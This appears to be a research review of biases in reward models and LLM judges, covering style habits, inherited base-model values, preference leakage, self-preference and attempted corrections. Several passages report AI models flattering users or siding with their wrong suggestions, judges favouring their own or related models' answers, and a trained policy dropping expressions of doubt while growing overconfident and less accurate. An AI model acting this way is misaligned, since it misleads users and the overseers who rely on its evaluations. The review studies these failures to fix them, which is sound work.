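If language models write nearly all the answers in preference data, human writing is unlike what the reward model was trained on. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) tested how reward models score human writing, looking for a way to detect machine-written text. An existing reward model with 500 million parameters scored a randomly chosen GPT-4 story above a randomly chosen human one 92.8% of the time.

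The figure averaged 79.0% across fiction, news and biomedical writing. The gap between the scores for human and machine text was smaller for biomedical texts than for stories or student essays. Three other reward models, based on Gemma and Llama 3, also scored machine text higher. The larger of the two Gemma models separated human from machine text more clearly than the smaller one.

These results could mean that reward models undervalue human writing, or that GPT-4 wrote better stories than the people in the sample. Lee and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They compare a language model trained for human approval to a Go program trained to win, which can become better than the people it learned from. But they did not ask readers which texts they preferred. Having readers judge the same pairs blind would show how often the reward model's scores differ from readers' preferences,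 and whether its errors mostly favor the GPT-4 text.

A reward model's ability to judge unfamiliar prompts and answers matters when developers use it to filter data. They may add human writing as a source of outside information, then use the reward model to remove poor examples. If the reward model undervalues human writing, it will remove good human examples and keep model-written ones of the same quality.

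### Questions with many good answers

Reward models also have trouble with requests that have no single best answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 15 model-written answers to each of 50 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. Twenty-five people rated every answer from 1 to 5. The paper also collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers, recording which answer people preferred and how strongly. Most preference datasets have only a few labels per item, too few to tell real differences in taste from careless labelling.

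Scores from six reward models that ranked highly on the original RewardBench matched average human ratings less well among answers of similar quality and among answers that people disagreed about. Language models acting as judges showed the same pattern.

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because correlations fall when answers vary less in quality. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then $\sqrt{1/2}$, about 0.71. Among answers whose quality has a variance of only 0.25, it falls to $\sqrt{0.25/1.25}$, about 0.45, even though the errors are no larger. Answers that divide people also vary less in average rating, because their high and low ratings average out near the middle of the scale. The lower correlations therefore do not prove that reward models make bigger mistakes on these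 answers.

A scoring mistake of a given size can do more harm when people like two answers equally. The two scores should then be equal, because training can turn even a small accidental gap into a strong preference for one answer. RewardBench 2 tests a simple version of this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a reward model should score all the correct answers about equally and above any wrong one. With the same training data, a reward model built on Tülu 3 8B scored 60.6 on these questions and one built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 87.6. So not all reward models have this weakness, at least when the correct answers are clear.

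*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged three parts of that claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They did not examine *Artificial Hivemind*'s comparison of reward models with human ratings, so their criticism leaves that result unchanged.

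Schaeffer and colleagues first challenge the paper's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They obtained 2,150 answers from the original team, written by 43 models, and found that 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. Among 750 answers they collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% used weaving. They describe this pattern as one dominant idea with many rare alternatives.

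The second criticism concerns the standard for calling answers similar. Jiang and colleagues used a scale on which unrelated texts score about 0.1, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their score even when the ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

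Finally, they dispute that developers need to change model training to get more varied answers. Rewording the request, for instance by asking for an unexpected comparison, made answers more varied on the same kind of measure, but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

The corrected picture of the time metaphors is less worrying for reward models than it would be if every answer fell into one of two groups. In random pairs from these two collections, 18% to 31% would pair a river with another metaphor, so labellers would have many chances to show whether they prefer the alternatives. But only 1% to 4% of pairs would have no river in either answer, so there would be little data on which of the rarer metaphors people like best.

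## Are a generator's writing habits learned as signs of quality?

Reward models overrate some habits of model-written text, including vagueness and jargon. Lists are the habit most clearly preferred in their training data, but people favour them about as much as reward models do. Some recent reward models penalise long answers, which older ones favoured. To call a habit a bias, researchers have to separate its effect from the quality of the answers it appears in.

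### Isolating five habits

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests five habits: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each habit, the researchers built 100 pairs of answers meant to differ only in that habit. To make each pair, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add the habit, then rewrote that version to remove it. The test compares only the two rewrites, so any side effect of rewriting, such as smoother prose, should appear in both.

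Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers judged the pairs for four of the habits. Three of the paper's authors judged the pairs for vagueness, where the questions were about language-processing research.

The team then calculated two rates. Skew is the share of pairs in which a reward model prefers the answer with the habit. Miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. Suppose people prefer the wordier answer in 30 of 100 pairs, and a reward model prefers it in 30 different pairs. Both have a skew of 30%, but they disagree on 60 pairs. A good reward model should have zero miscalibration and the same skew as people, which doesn't have to be 50%.

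Four reward models trained on Skywork AI's first public dataset disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. Individual annotators agreed with the majority 78% of the time, even with their own votes counted in it, so noise in the human judgments explains part of the models' disagreement. Averaged across the five habits, having more of a habit correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

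The averages combine very different results for individual features. The reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. They preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, so the gap came mainly from people's dislike of jargon, which the reward models did not share. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, those two rates would have produced disagreement in about 49% of pairs, but the actual figure was over 50%.

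The rewrites did not always change only one habit. In the paper's example of a lengthened answer, GPT-4o also added technical terms. In its example of vagueness, the vague answer is also a list of points with headings, while the specific one is in paragraphs. The instruction printed for removing structure is actually an instruction to remove agreeable language. If the team used it as printed, the structure pairs are unreliable too.

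### Tracing the habits to the training pairs

The team also looked for the habits in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, almost the same rate as in the earlier stock-phrase example. When only one answer used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. These rates may partly reflect quality because, unlike in the stock-phrase example, the answers also differed in other ways.

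These imbalances explain only some of the errors. Structure had the larger imbalance, but it was the habit on which reward models and people agreed most. Length, vagueness and sycophancy correlated about equally with the recorded choices and with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, so the training labels did not favour these habits much more than people do. The base model's existing associations and overlap between habits may also contribute to the errors. For instance, if vague answers often come as lists, a learned preference for lists would raise the scores of vague answers.

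Models made most of the recorded choices that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes as human. According to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an older reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 59,539 of the dataset's original 81,973 pairs, GPT-4 labelled 8,504, and people labelled 13,930, or 17%. The version used to train the four reward models had about 5,000 fewer pairs, all removed from the part that ArmoRM labelled. In 6,709 of the human-labelled pairs, the labels recorded whether a request was harmful and whether the answer refused it, and a fixed rule then decided which answer was better.

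ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt in its share of the data, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected ones. Any bias it had toward lists would therefore pass into the labels. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones, and they suspected a bias. They adjusted the scores when selecting pairs, but this did not change which answer in a pair was labeled as chosen.

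*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a habit that merely accompanies a generator's better answers can be rewarded even when the labeller dislikes it.

Human labellers can also prefer the kind of text that generators tend to write. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour text to which base models assign high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. A reward model that fitted such labels perfectly would reproduce that preference. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that answer style affects users' votes and is hard to separate from real preference.

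A reward model can learn to prefer either AI or human prose, depending on who labels its training data. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI-written literary passages with passages by expert writers. When the AI worked from instructions and examples, 516 college-educated readers favoured its passages for writing quality, with odds of 1.82 relative to the human ones. But 28 readers with a Master of Fine Arts favoured the experts' passages, with odds of only 0.13 for the AI's.

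Model judges may add biases that people lack. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. The reward models, trained mostly on labels from ArmoRM, preferred it slightly less often than people did. But a judge's preferences do not simply follow its own writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing as judges.

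These findings do not show how much of the bias comes from the answers, from people or from model labels. Researchers could separate the effect of the labels by having people and a model label the same pairs, then training one reward model on each set of labels.

### Biases in newer reward models

Skywork AI reports that its *Skywork-Reward-V2* models, trained on the much larger dataset that people helped to filter, resist style biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models, along with a strong reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Most of the test questions had known answers, so the researchers could vary style while holding correctness fixed.

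In the test of length, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer to each grade-school mathematics problem. The verbose answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. The table shows the percentage of times each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after correction |
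|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it favoured verbose answers. The four newer models favoured shorter answers, often preferring a shorter wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove the earlier bias towards verbosity.

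All five also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made them rank it above a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. They also preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When a question listed several options, their order affected accuracy.

Fein and colleagues correct such biases by editing the reward model's internal representation of an answer, the list of numbers $h$ from which its last layer computes the score. They average $h$ over examples with the habit and over examples without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$, and the correction removes the part of $h$ that lies along it:

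$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

If the score is $w \cdot h$, the correction subtracts $(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$ from it, without any retraining. The score changes most for answers that show the habit strongly, falling if the reward model favours the habit and rising if the model penalises it.

The correction narrowed the gaps for length in all five reward models and almost eliminated the average penalty for doubt. It reduced the effect of option order in only some models. Applying all three corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a separate test, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to everyday requests. The length correction raised the length-adjusted win rate of the selected answers for four models but lowered it for the Allen Institute's model.

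The correction did not work for sycophancy. Even on questions that the reward models otherwise got right, they preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time. For the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B, the correction reduced such errors on one set of tasks from 36.5% to 16.0%. But the model also accepted the user's suggestion less often when the user was right and the model had got the question wrong, with the rate falling from 57.0% to 16.8%. Agreement with users who are right and with users who are wrong apparently lies along much the same direction, so removing one also removes the other.

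### Preferences for particular models' styles

Fein and colleagues also found that scores vary with how closely an answer resembles a particular model's writing. They measured the average log-probability per byte that a language model $m$ assigns to an answer, called $s_m$, then subtracted the median for nine other models:

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k.$$

A high value means that the answer is more predictable under $m$ than under the other models. Fein and colleagues calculated this value for 4,800 answers that 24 models wrote to real chatbot prompts, and compared it with the reward models' scores.

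The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers closer to the style of Qwen2.5 7B, with larger correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The Skywork models gave lower scores to text that resembled Llama 2's, while DeBERTa gave it higher scores.

Fein and colleagues conclude that model style contaminates the scores, but they did not hold quality fixed. Answers that resemble a stronger model's writing may be better, and if so, even a perfect reward model would show a correlation. Differences in quality cannot explain all of the disagreement over Llama 2, though DeBERTa measures quality poorly. Rewriting the same content in several models' styles would be a more direct test. On one benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models' preferences persisted after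 paraphrasing, which suggests that they depended mainly on content.

Fein and colleagues do not think a simple linear correction can fix the preference for model styles, because that preference is entangled with content and changes with the prompt. A separate question is whether a reward model favours the style of models related to it, as in preference leakage.

### Repairing a reward model with counterfactual pairs

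*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tries to correct the five habits through further training with counterfactual data augmentation. The researchers searched the Skywork data for pairs in which neither answer had a given habit. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add the habit, and the chosen answer stayed the preferred one. The reward models trained on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each habit. For structure and jargon, the researchers also added 250 examples from a collection of chatbot conversations.

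Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, though the gains were uneven. Scores on the original RewardBench barely changed.

| Habit | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
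| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The results for structure and sycophancy may have got worse because the method only pushes the reward model away from a habit. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 1.0 to correctness and 0.6 to lists. In a new pair, the chosen answer is correct prose and the rejected one is an incorrect list, so training raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount. After a change of 0.5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.1. After a further 0.3, they are 1.8 and −0.2, and the reward model penalises lists even for readers who want them. The counterfactual pairs do not keep the weight from falling too far, because the habit appears only in rejected answers. The reward models had already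 matched people's overall preference for structure, so any push away from lists was too much.

### Whether it matters that a model wrote the repair data

For the new pairs, the researchers decided which habits were undesirable, so GPT-4o did not have to judge which answer was better. One such decision determined the labels of up to 1,000 pairs. Because the decision comes from outside GPT-4o, it can correct a bias that GPT-4o shares, as long as GPT-4o can follow an instruction to add the habit. But if the researchers are wrong about what people want, every pair repeats their mistake.

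GPT-4o's habits can still enter the data through the rewriting. In the repair data, it rewrote only the rejected answers, so a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's style. That shortcut would not improve the test results, because GPT-4o rewrote both answers in each test pair. But GPT-4o added vagueness in both the repair data and the test, so a reward model may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's particular way of being vague. Testing on pairs written by people or by an unrelated model would show how far the repair generalises. The Skywork data already included the 8,504 GPT-4-labelled pairs, which other researchers had made with language models to counter common biases, but the five habits still caused errors.

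The larger limitation is that developers must already know which biases to correct. Two newer methods, *BiasReducer* (2026) and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), avoid retraining the whole reward model but also start from a list of known features, such as length. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for biases that nobody has named. A model proposes reasons for a reward model's choices. The method keeps a reason only if the choice contradicts a human preference and changing the proposed feature changes the scores as predicted. Human labels are therefore still necessary to tell a bias from a good reason.

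Correcting a known habit can also make another one worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a *Skywork-Reward-V2* model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while Llama's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. A likely explanation is that expressions of doubt make answers longer and the reward model already gives answers containing them lower scores, so dropping them is an easy way to shorten an answer.

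Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot reliably show whether a repair to a reward model worked or just made the model favor a different habit, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Testers need to examine the answers a policy writes after training on the repaired reward model. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported information about those answers to establish success. They recommend trying each repair with at least two different policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

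## Do reward models favour the models they are related to?

Reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model's family. Language models used as judges have a much stronger preference for models trained on the judge's own answers, and a reward model trained on such a judge's labels could pick up the same preference. Some of this favouritism is justified, because a related model sometimes writes the better answer.

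A reward model and a generator can be related through weights, text or labels. They share weights if both start from the same language model. They share text if the reward model trained on answers from the generator or its relatives. They are related through labels if a relative of the generator chose the better answer in the training pairs. A developer can address the first by changing the base model, the second by changing the mix of generators, and the third by changing the judge.

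### Values that come with the weights

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences that come from the base model. They had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This search finds the true highest and lowest scores, which a sample of answers might miss. Earlier work had used it on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

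The team then tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. A dictionary from psychology supplied words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", so the scores depended on the question as well as the word. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed bell curves, a rank drawn from the family that favours a kind of word would be higher than one drawn from the other family about 61% of the time. Both families gave high scores to communion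 words. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama.

The language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, show the same contrast in the probabilities they give to the words. So do their pretrained versions, which have had no chat training. The difference therefore existed before anyone collected preferences.

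Christian and colleagues also searched for the words that best separate the two families. Let $p$ be the probability that Gemma gives to a word and $q$ the probability that Llama gives it. By the rearrangement behind DPO, $\log(q/p)$ acts as the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. On its own, this ratio is largest for words that neither model would ever say, so the team weighted it by the average probability:

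$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p).$$

A word with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a weighted score of almost zero, despite a log ratio of 6.9. A word with probabilities of 10% and 40% has a weighted score of 0.35, though its log ratio is only 1.4. The team compared seven Llama models with three Gemma models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

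### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

To see whether training removes the difference, the team trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. Some runs used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork AI, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection.

In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training, after which the remaining gap stopped changing. Switching to the other collection made little difference, but adding pairs narrowed the gap. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two families close together on agency and communion.

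Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and the gap between them and the other two families remained after training on about 100,000 pairs. Another research group's reward models still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 pairs. That group's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences.

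The inherited preference may persist because few pairs compare an answer that stresses freedom with one that stresses love, so most of the data have little effect on it. If so, a few thousand pairs written to make that comparison might reduce it more than another 100,000 general ones. The paper leaves such targeted remedies to future work.

The controlled runs also used small models and LoRA, a training method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Training all the weights might remove more of the inheritance. And few real answers are one word long, although the earlier work found similar patterns in replies of up to nine tokens.

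A reward model's inherited values matter more when the policy shares them. Suppose a policy that starts from Gemma is four times as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom", and a Gemma-based reward model scores "Love" 0.2 higher. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies those odds by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, which makes "Love" 30 times as likely. A Llama-based reward model with the opposite gap would leave "Freedom" nearly twice as likely as "Love". The KL penalty can't correct the inherited preference, because it keeps the policy close to a starting model that already has it. A reward model from another family might correct it, but Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a different starting model from the policy's often failed to improve the policy at all.

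### Whether reward models rank their own family higher

A Gemma-based reward model that gives "Love" a high score may not give Gemma's full-length answers high scores. In an appendix to *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues tested this more directly. They had eight language models answer 977 prompts, then had reward models with different base models rank the eight answers to each prompt.

The team could not control for differences in the answers' quality, so it compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. Suppose Qwen-based reward models rank Qwen's answers 2.5th on average, and other reward models rank them 3rd. Good writing could explain why all the reward models rank Qwen highly, but it would not by itself explain the half-place difference. By this measure, reward models favoured their own base model's answers by a small but statistically significant amount.

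Reward models built on Tülu 3 leaned differently from those built on Llama's own chat models, even though Tülu 3 and the Llama 3.1 chat models come from the same pretrained models. Later training must therefore explain at least part of the lean.

The appendix also reports that reward models trained on Tülu's preference data ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. Tülu's data included answers that Tülu had written, so these reward models had already seen its style. But the data was labelled by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's preferences may also have contributed. Reward models still leaned towards their base model's family when the team separated them by training data.

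Comparing reward models does not fully rule out that the lean towards related models is justified. A reward model built on Qwen might detect strengths in Qwen's answers that other reward models miss, especially in mathematics, where Qwen-based reward models did well on the benchmark. Factors other than family also affect the scores. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, even reward models built on Llama gave higher scores to text that resembled Qwen's.

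### Judges and the models that learned from them

The evidence about shared text is stronger for judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge inflates the scores of models trained on the judge's answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then fine-tuned separate copies of a pretrained model (the students) on each set of answers. Pairs of students answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and their teachers judged the results.

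For two students and their two teachers, the preference leakage score simplifies to

$$\frac12\left(\frac{a_1-b_1}{a_1+b_1}+\frac{a_2-b_2}{a_2+b_2}\right),$$

where $a_1$ is the first student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and $b_1$ is its win rate when the other teacher judges. The second student's rates are $a_2$ and $b_2$. Suppose each teacher prefers its own student 60% of the time. Each student then wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, and the score is 20%. If one student is simply better, both judges should prefer it by the same margin, and the score is zero.

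With Mistral 7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6% across the two benchmarks. If the students were evenly matched, this would mean that each judge preferred its own student 62% of the time. The score for Llama and Gemini was 16.4%. With the larger Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, these scores were 27.9% and 21.9%.

GPT-4o and Llama were the exception, with scores of −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. This does not prove that the two judges are unbiased, because the score is zero whenever two judges agree about their students, and judges with the same biases could agree. Comparing both students with one trained on human writing, and having people judge the same answers, would help show whether the judges share biases.

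The team then varied the relationship and the training method, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students. The last column gives the win rates that would produce each average score if the students were evenly matched.

| Relationship or method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average | Win rate under own judge v. other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% | 62% v. 38% |
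| Judge's student wrote them, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% | 60% v. 40% |
| Judge's student wrote them, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% | 61% v. 39% |
| Same family and series as the judge | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% | 54% v. 46% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 51% v. 49% |
| Judge only labelled pairs, for DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 53% v. 47% |
| Judge's answers appeared only as examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% | 49% v. 51% |

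For these two rows, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. The judge favoured the new model almost as much as a model trained directly on its answers, so its influence lasted through a second generation of training, even when the prompts changed.

Belonging to the same family mattered less. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the judges. The older judges are more distant relatives, but they are also weaker. A judge that often chooses at random will show little favour to any model, so part of the drop may come from noise.

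Leakage also rose steadily with the share of the training data that came from the judge, and there was no threshold below which it vanished. Li and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples and made up the rest with either human-written answers or answers from many other models. The judge also tended to favour the smallest students most. The team suggests that small models learn mainly the features that recur most often, such as format.

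### What the judges respond to

When asked to identify their student models' answers, the judge models did no better than guessing. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance. The students' answers therefore differed in detectable ways, and those differences could influence a judge even if it could not identify which student wrote an answer.

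Part of that signature is style. The team also had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time. For GPT and Gemini, removing style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change cut the score less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Rewriting also gives every answer a little of Qwen's style, which could reduce the differences on its own. Leakage was lowest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher for writing and programming.

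To test remedies, the team used pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model trained on the output of GPT-4 or its relatives. It measured error bias, which is how much more often GPT-4 wrongly picks the related model's answer than wrongly rejects it. Suppose GPT-4 picks the related answer in 40 of 100 pairs where people prefer the other one, and rejects the related answer in 22 of 100 pairs where people prefer it. The error bias is 40 minus 22, or 18 percentage points. General inaccuracy would raise both error rates and mostly cancel out.

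GPT-4 started with an error bias of 17.8. Contextual calibration, which adjusts its scores using a separate set of examples, reduced this to 7.3. Asking it to reason first reduced the bias only to 15.6. A prompting remedy and paraphrasing the answers each left it slightly higher than before. Removing style had roughly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini, but the results may differ because the two tests used different judges and answers.

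Leakage of this kind may also have inflated SynPO's reported gains, because the model that judged SynPO had also written its reference answers.

### How far this carries over to reward models

Li and colleagues did not test reward models, so their results apply to one only if it learns the judge's favouritism from the judge's labels. Suppose a dataset pairs answers from a judge's student with equally good answers from other models, and the judge picks its student's answer 62% of the time. The ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would then multiply the odds of the student's style by about 130, by the same arithmetic as for the stock phrase.

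Few datasets are so one-sided. In UltraFeedback, for example, most pairs had no answer from GPT-4, the judge. Calibrating the judge before it labels the data would also help, because the reward model can only learn bias that remains in the labels.

The DPO result is the closest to a test of a reward model, because DPO trains an implicit reward from preference pairs. In that experiment, the students first learned to answer from human-written examples, and GPT-4o or Gemini then chose the better answer in each training pair. The score of 5.2% suggests that training on a judge's labels passes on its preferences much less than training on its answers does. On AlpacaEval the score was only 2.7%, which could be due to chance, since it is no further from zero than the average of −2.7% for students that had only seen the judge's answers as examples.

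But the DPO score measures how the policy changed, and a separate reward model might learn more of the judge's preferences than one round of DPO shows. To test this, researchers could label the same pairs with GPT-4o and Gemini, train one reward model on each set of labels, and calculate the leakage score with the two reward models as judges.

### When the relative is simply better

Favouring a related model's answer is a mistake when that answer is no better than the alternative. *Preference Leakage* cannot show whether this is happening for most of its questions, because they have no agreed answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers could be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The team showed each pair in both orders to cancel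 any preference for the answer that came first.

The strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, the team calculated how often a judge that chose its own answer was right. Qwen2.5 72B was right 96.6% of the time on mathematics, and the largest Qwen and Llama judges were right 81% to 89% of the time on facts and programming. Better problem-solvers were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between the two abilities.

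When Qwen2.5 72B judged pairs in which its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own answer in 86% of cases on mathematics and 73% on factual questions.

These findings are compatible because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a judge model wrote one of the two answers in each of 1,000 pairs, and each pair has one correct answer. The judge's answer is correct in 960 pairs, and it picks that answer in 950 of them. In the other 40 pairs its answer is wrong, and it picks that answer in 34. So when the judge picks its own answer, it is right 950 times out of 984, or 96.5%, even though it picks its own answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer is wrong. If a developer used these verdicts as training labels, nearly all the labels that favoured the judge would be correct, but the wrong ones would be concentrated on the kinds of question the judge answers badly.

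### Favouritism or a hard question

A judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by changing the author. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. The difference in the judge's votes measures how much more it favours itself:

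$$\Delta s = s(\text{own worse answer}) - s(\text{another model's worse answer}),$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the answer over the rival's. If a judge gives its own worse answer a 40% chance and another model's worse answer 36%, only 4 points are favouritism.

The team repeated the experiments of four earlier papers, including those of Chen and colleagues. On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows results for everyday requests from AlpacaEval, where three other models decided by majority vote which answer was worse.

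| Judge | Vote for own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5 | 22.9 |

The smallest Qwen judge was close to guessing. Larger ones chose their own worse answers less often, but a greater share of the mistakes they did make was specific to their own answers. For Qwen2.5 32B, that share was more than half. Some of the stronger judges therefore still show a real bias after the correction.

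The correction is a good test of whether judges favour themselves, but it can also remove too much to show whether their labels are safe for training a reward model. If a judge and another model have both learned the same false date, the judge may choose that date whichever model wrote it. The comparison then shows no favouritism, even though every such label is wrong. Related models are especially likely to share such mistakes. If the substitute answer comes from a relative of the judge, the comparison also cancels any favour the judge shows to relatives.

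Evidence is also mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict makes a judge favour its own answers less. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found little sign that reasoning reduced the favouritism that remained after their correction. Reasoning may help a judge work out the right answer without changing how it treats its own answers.

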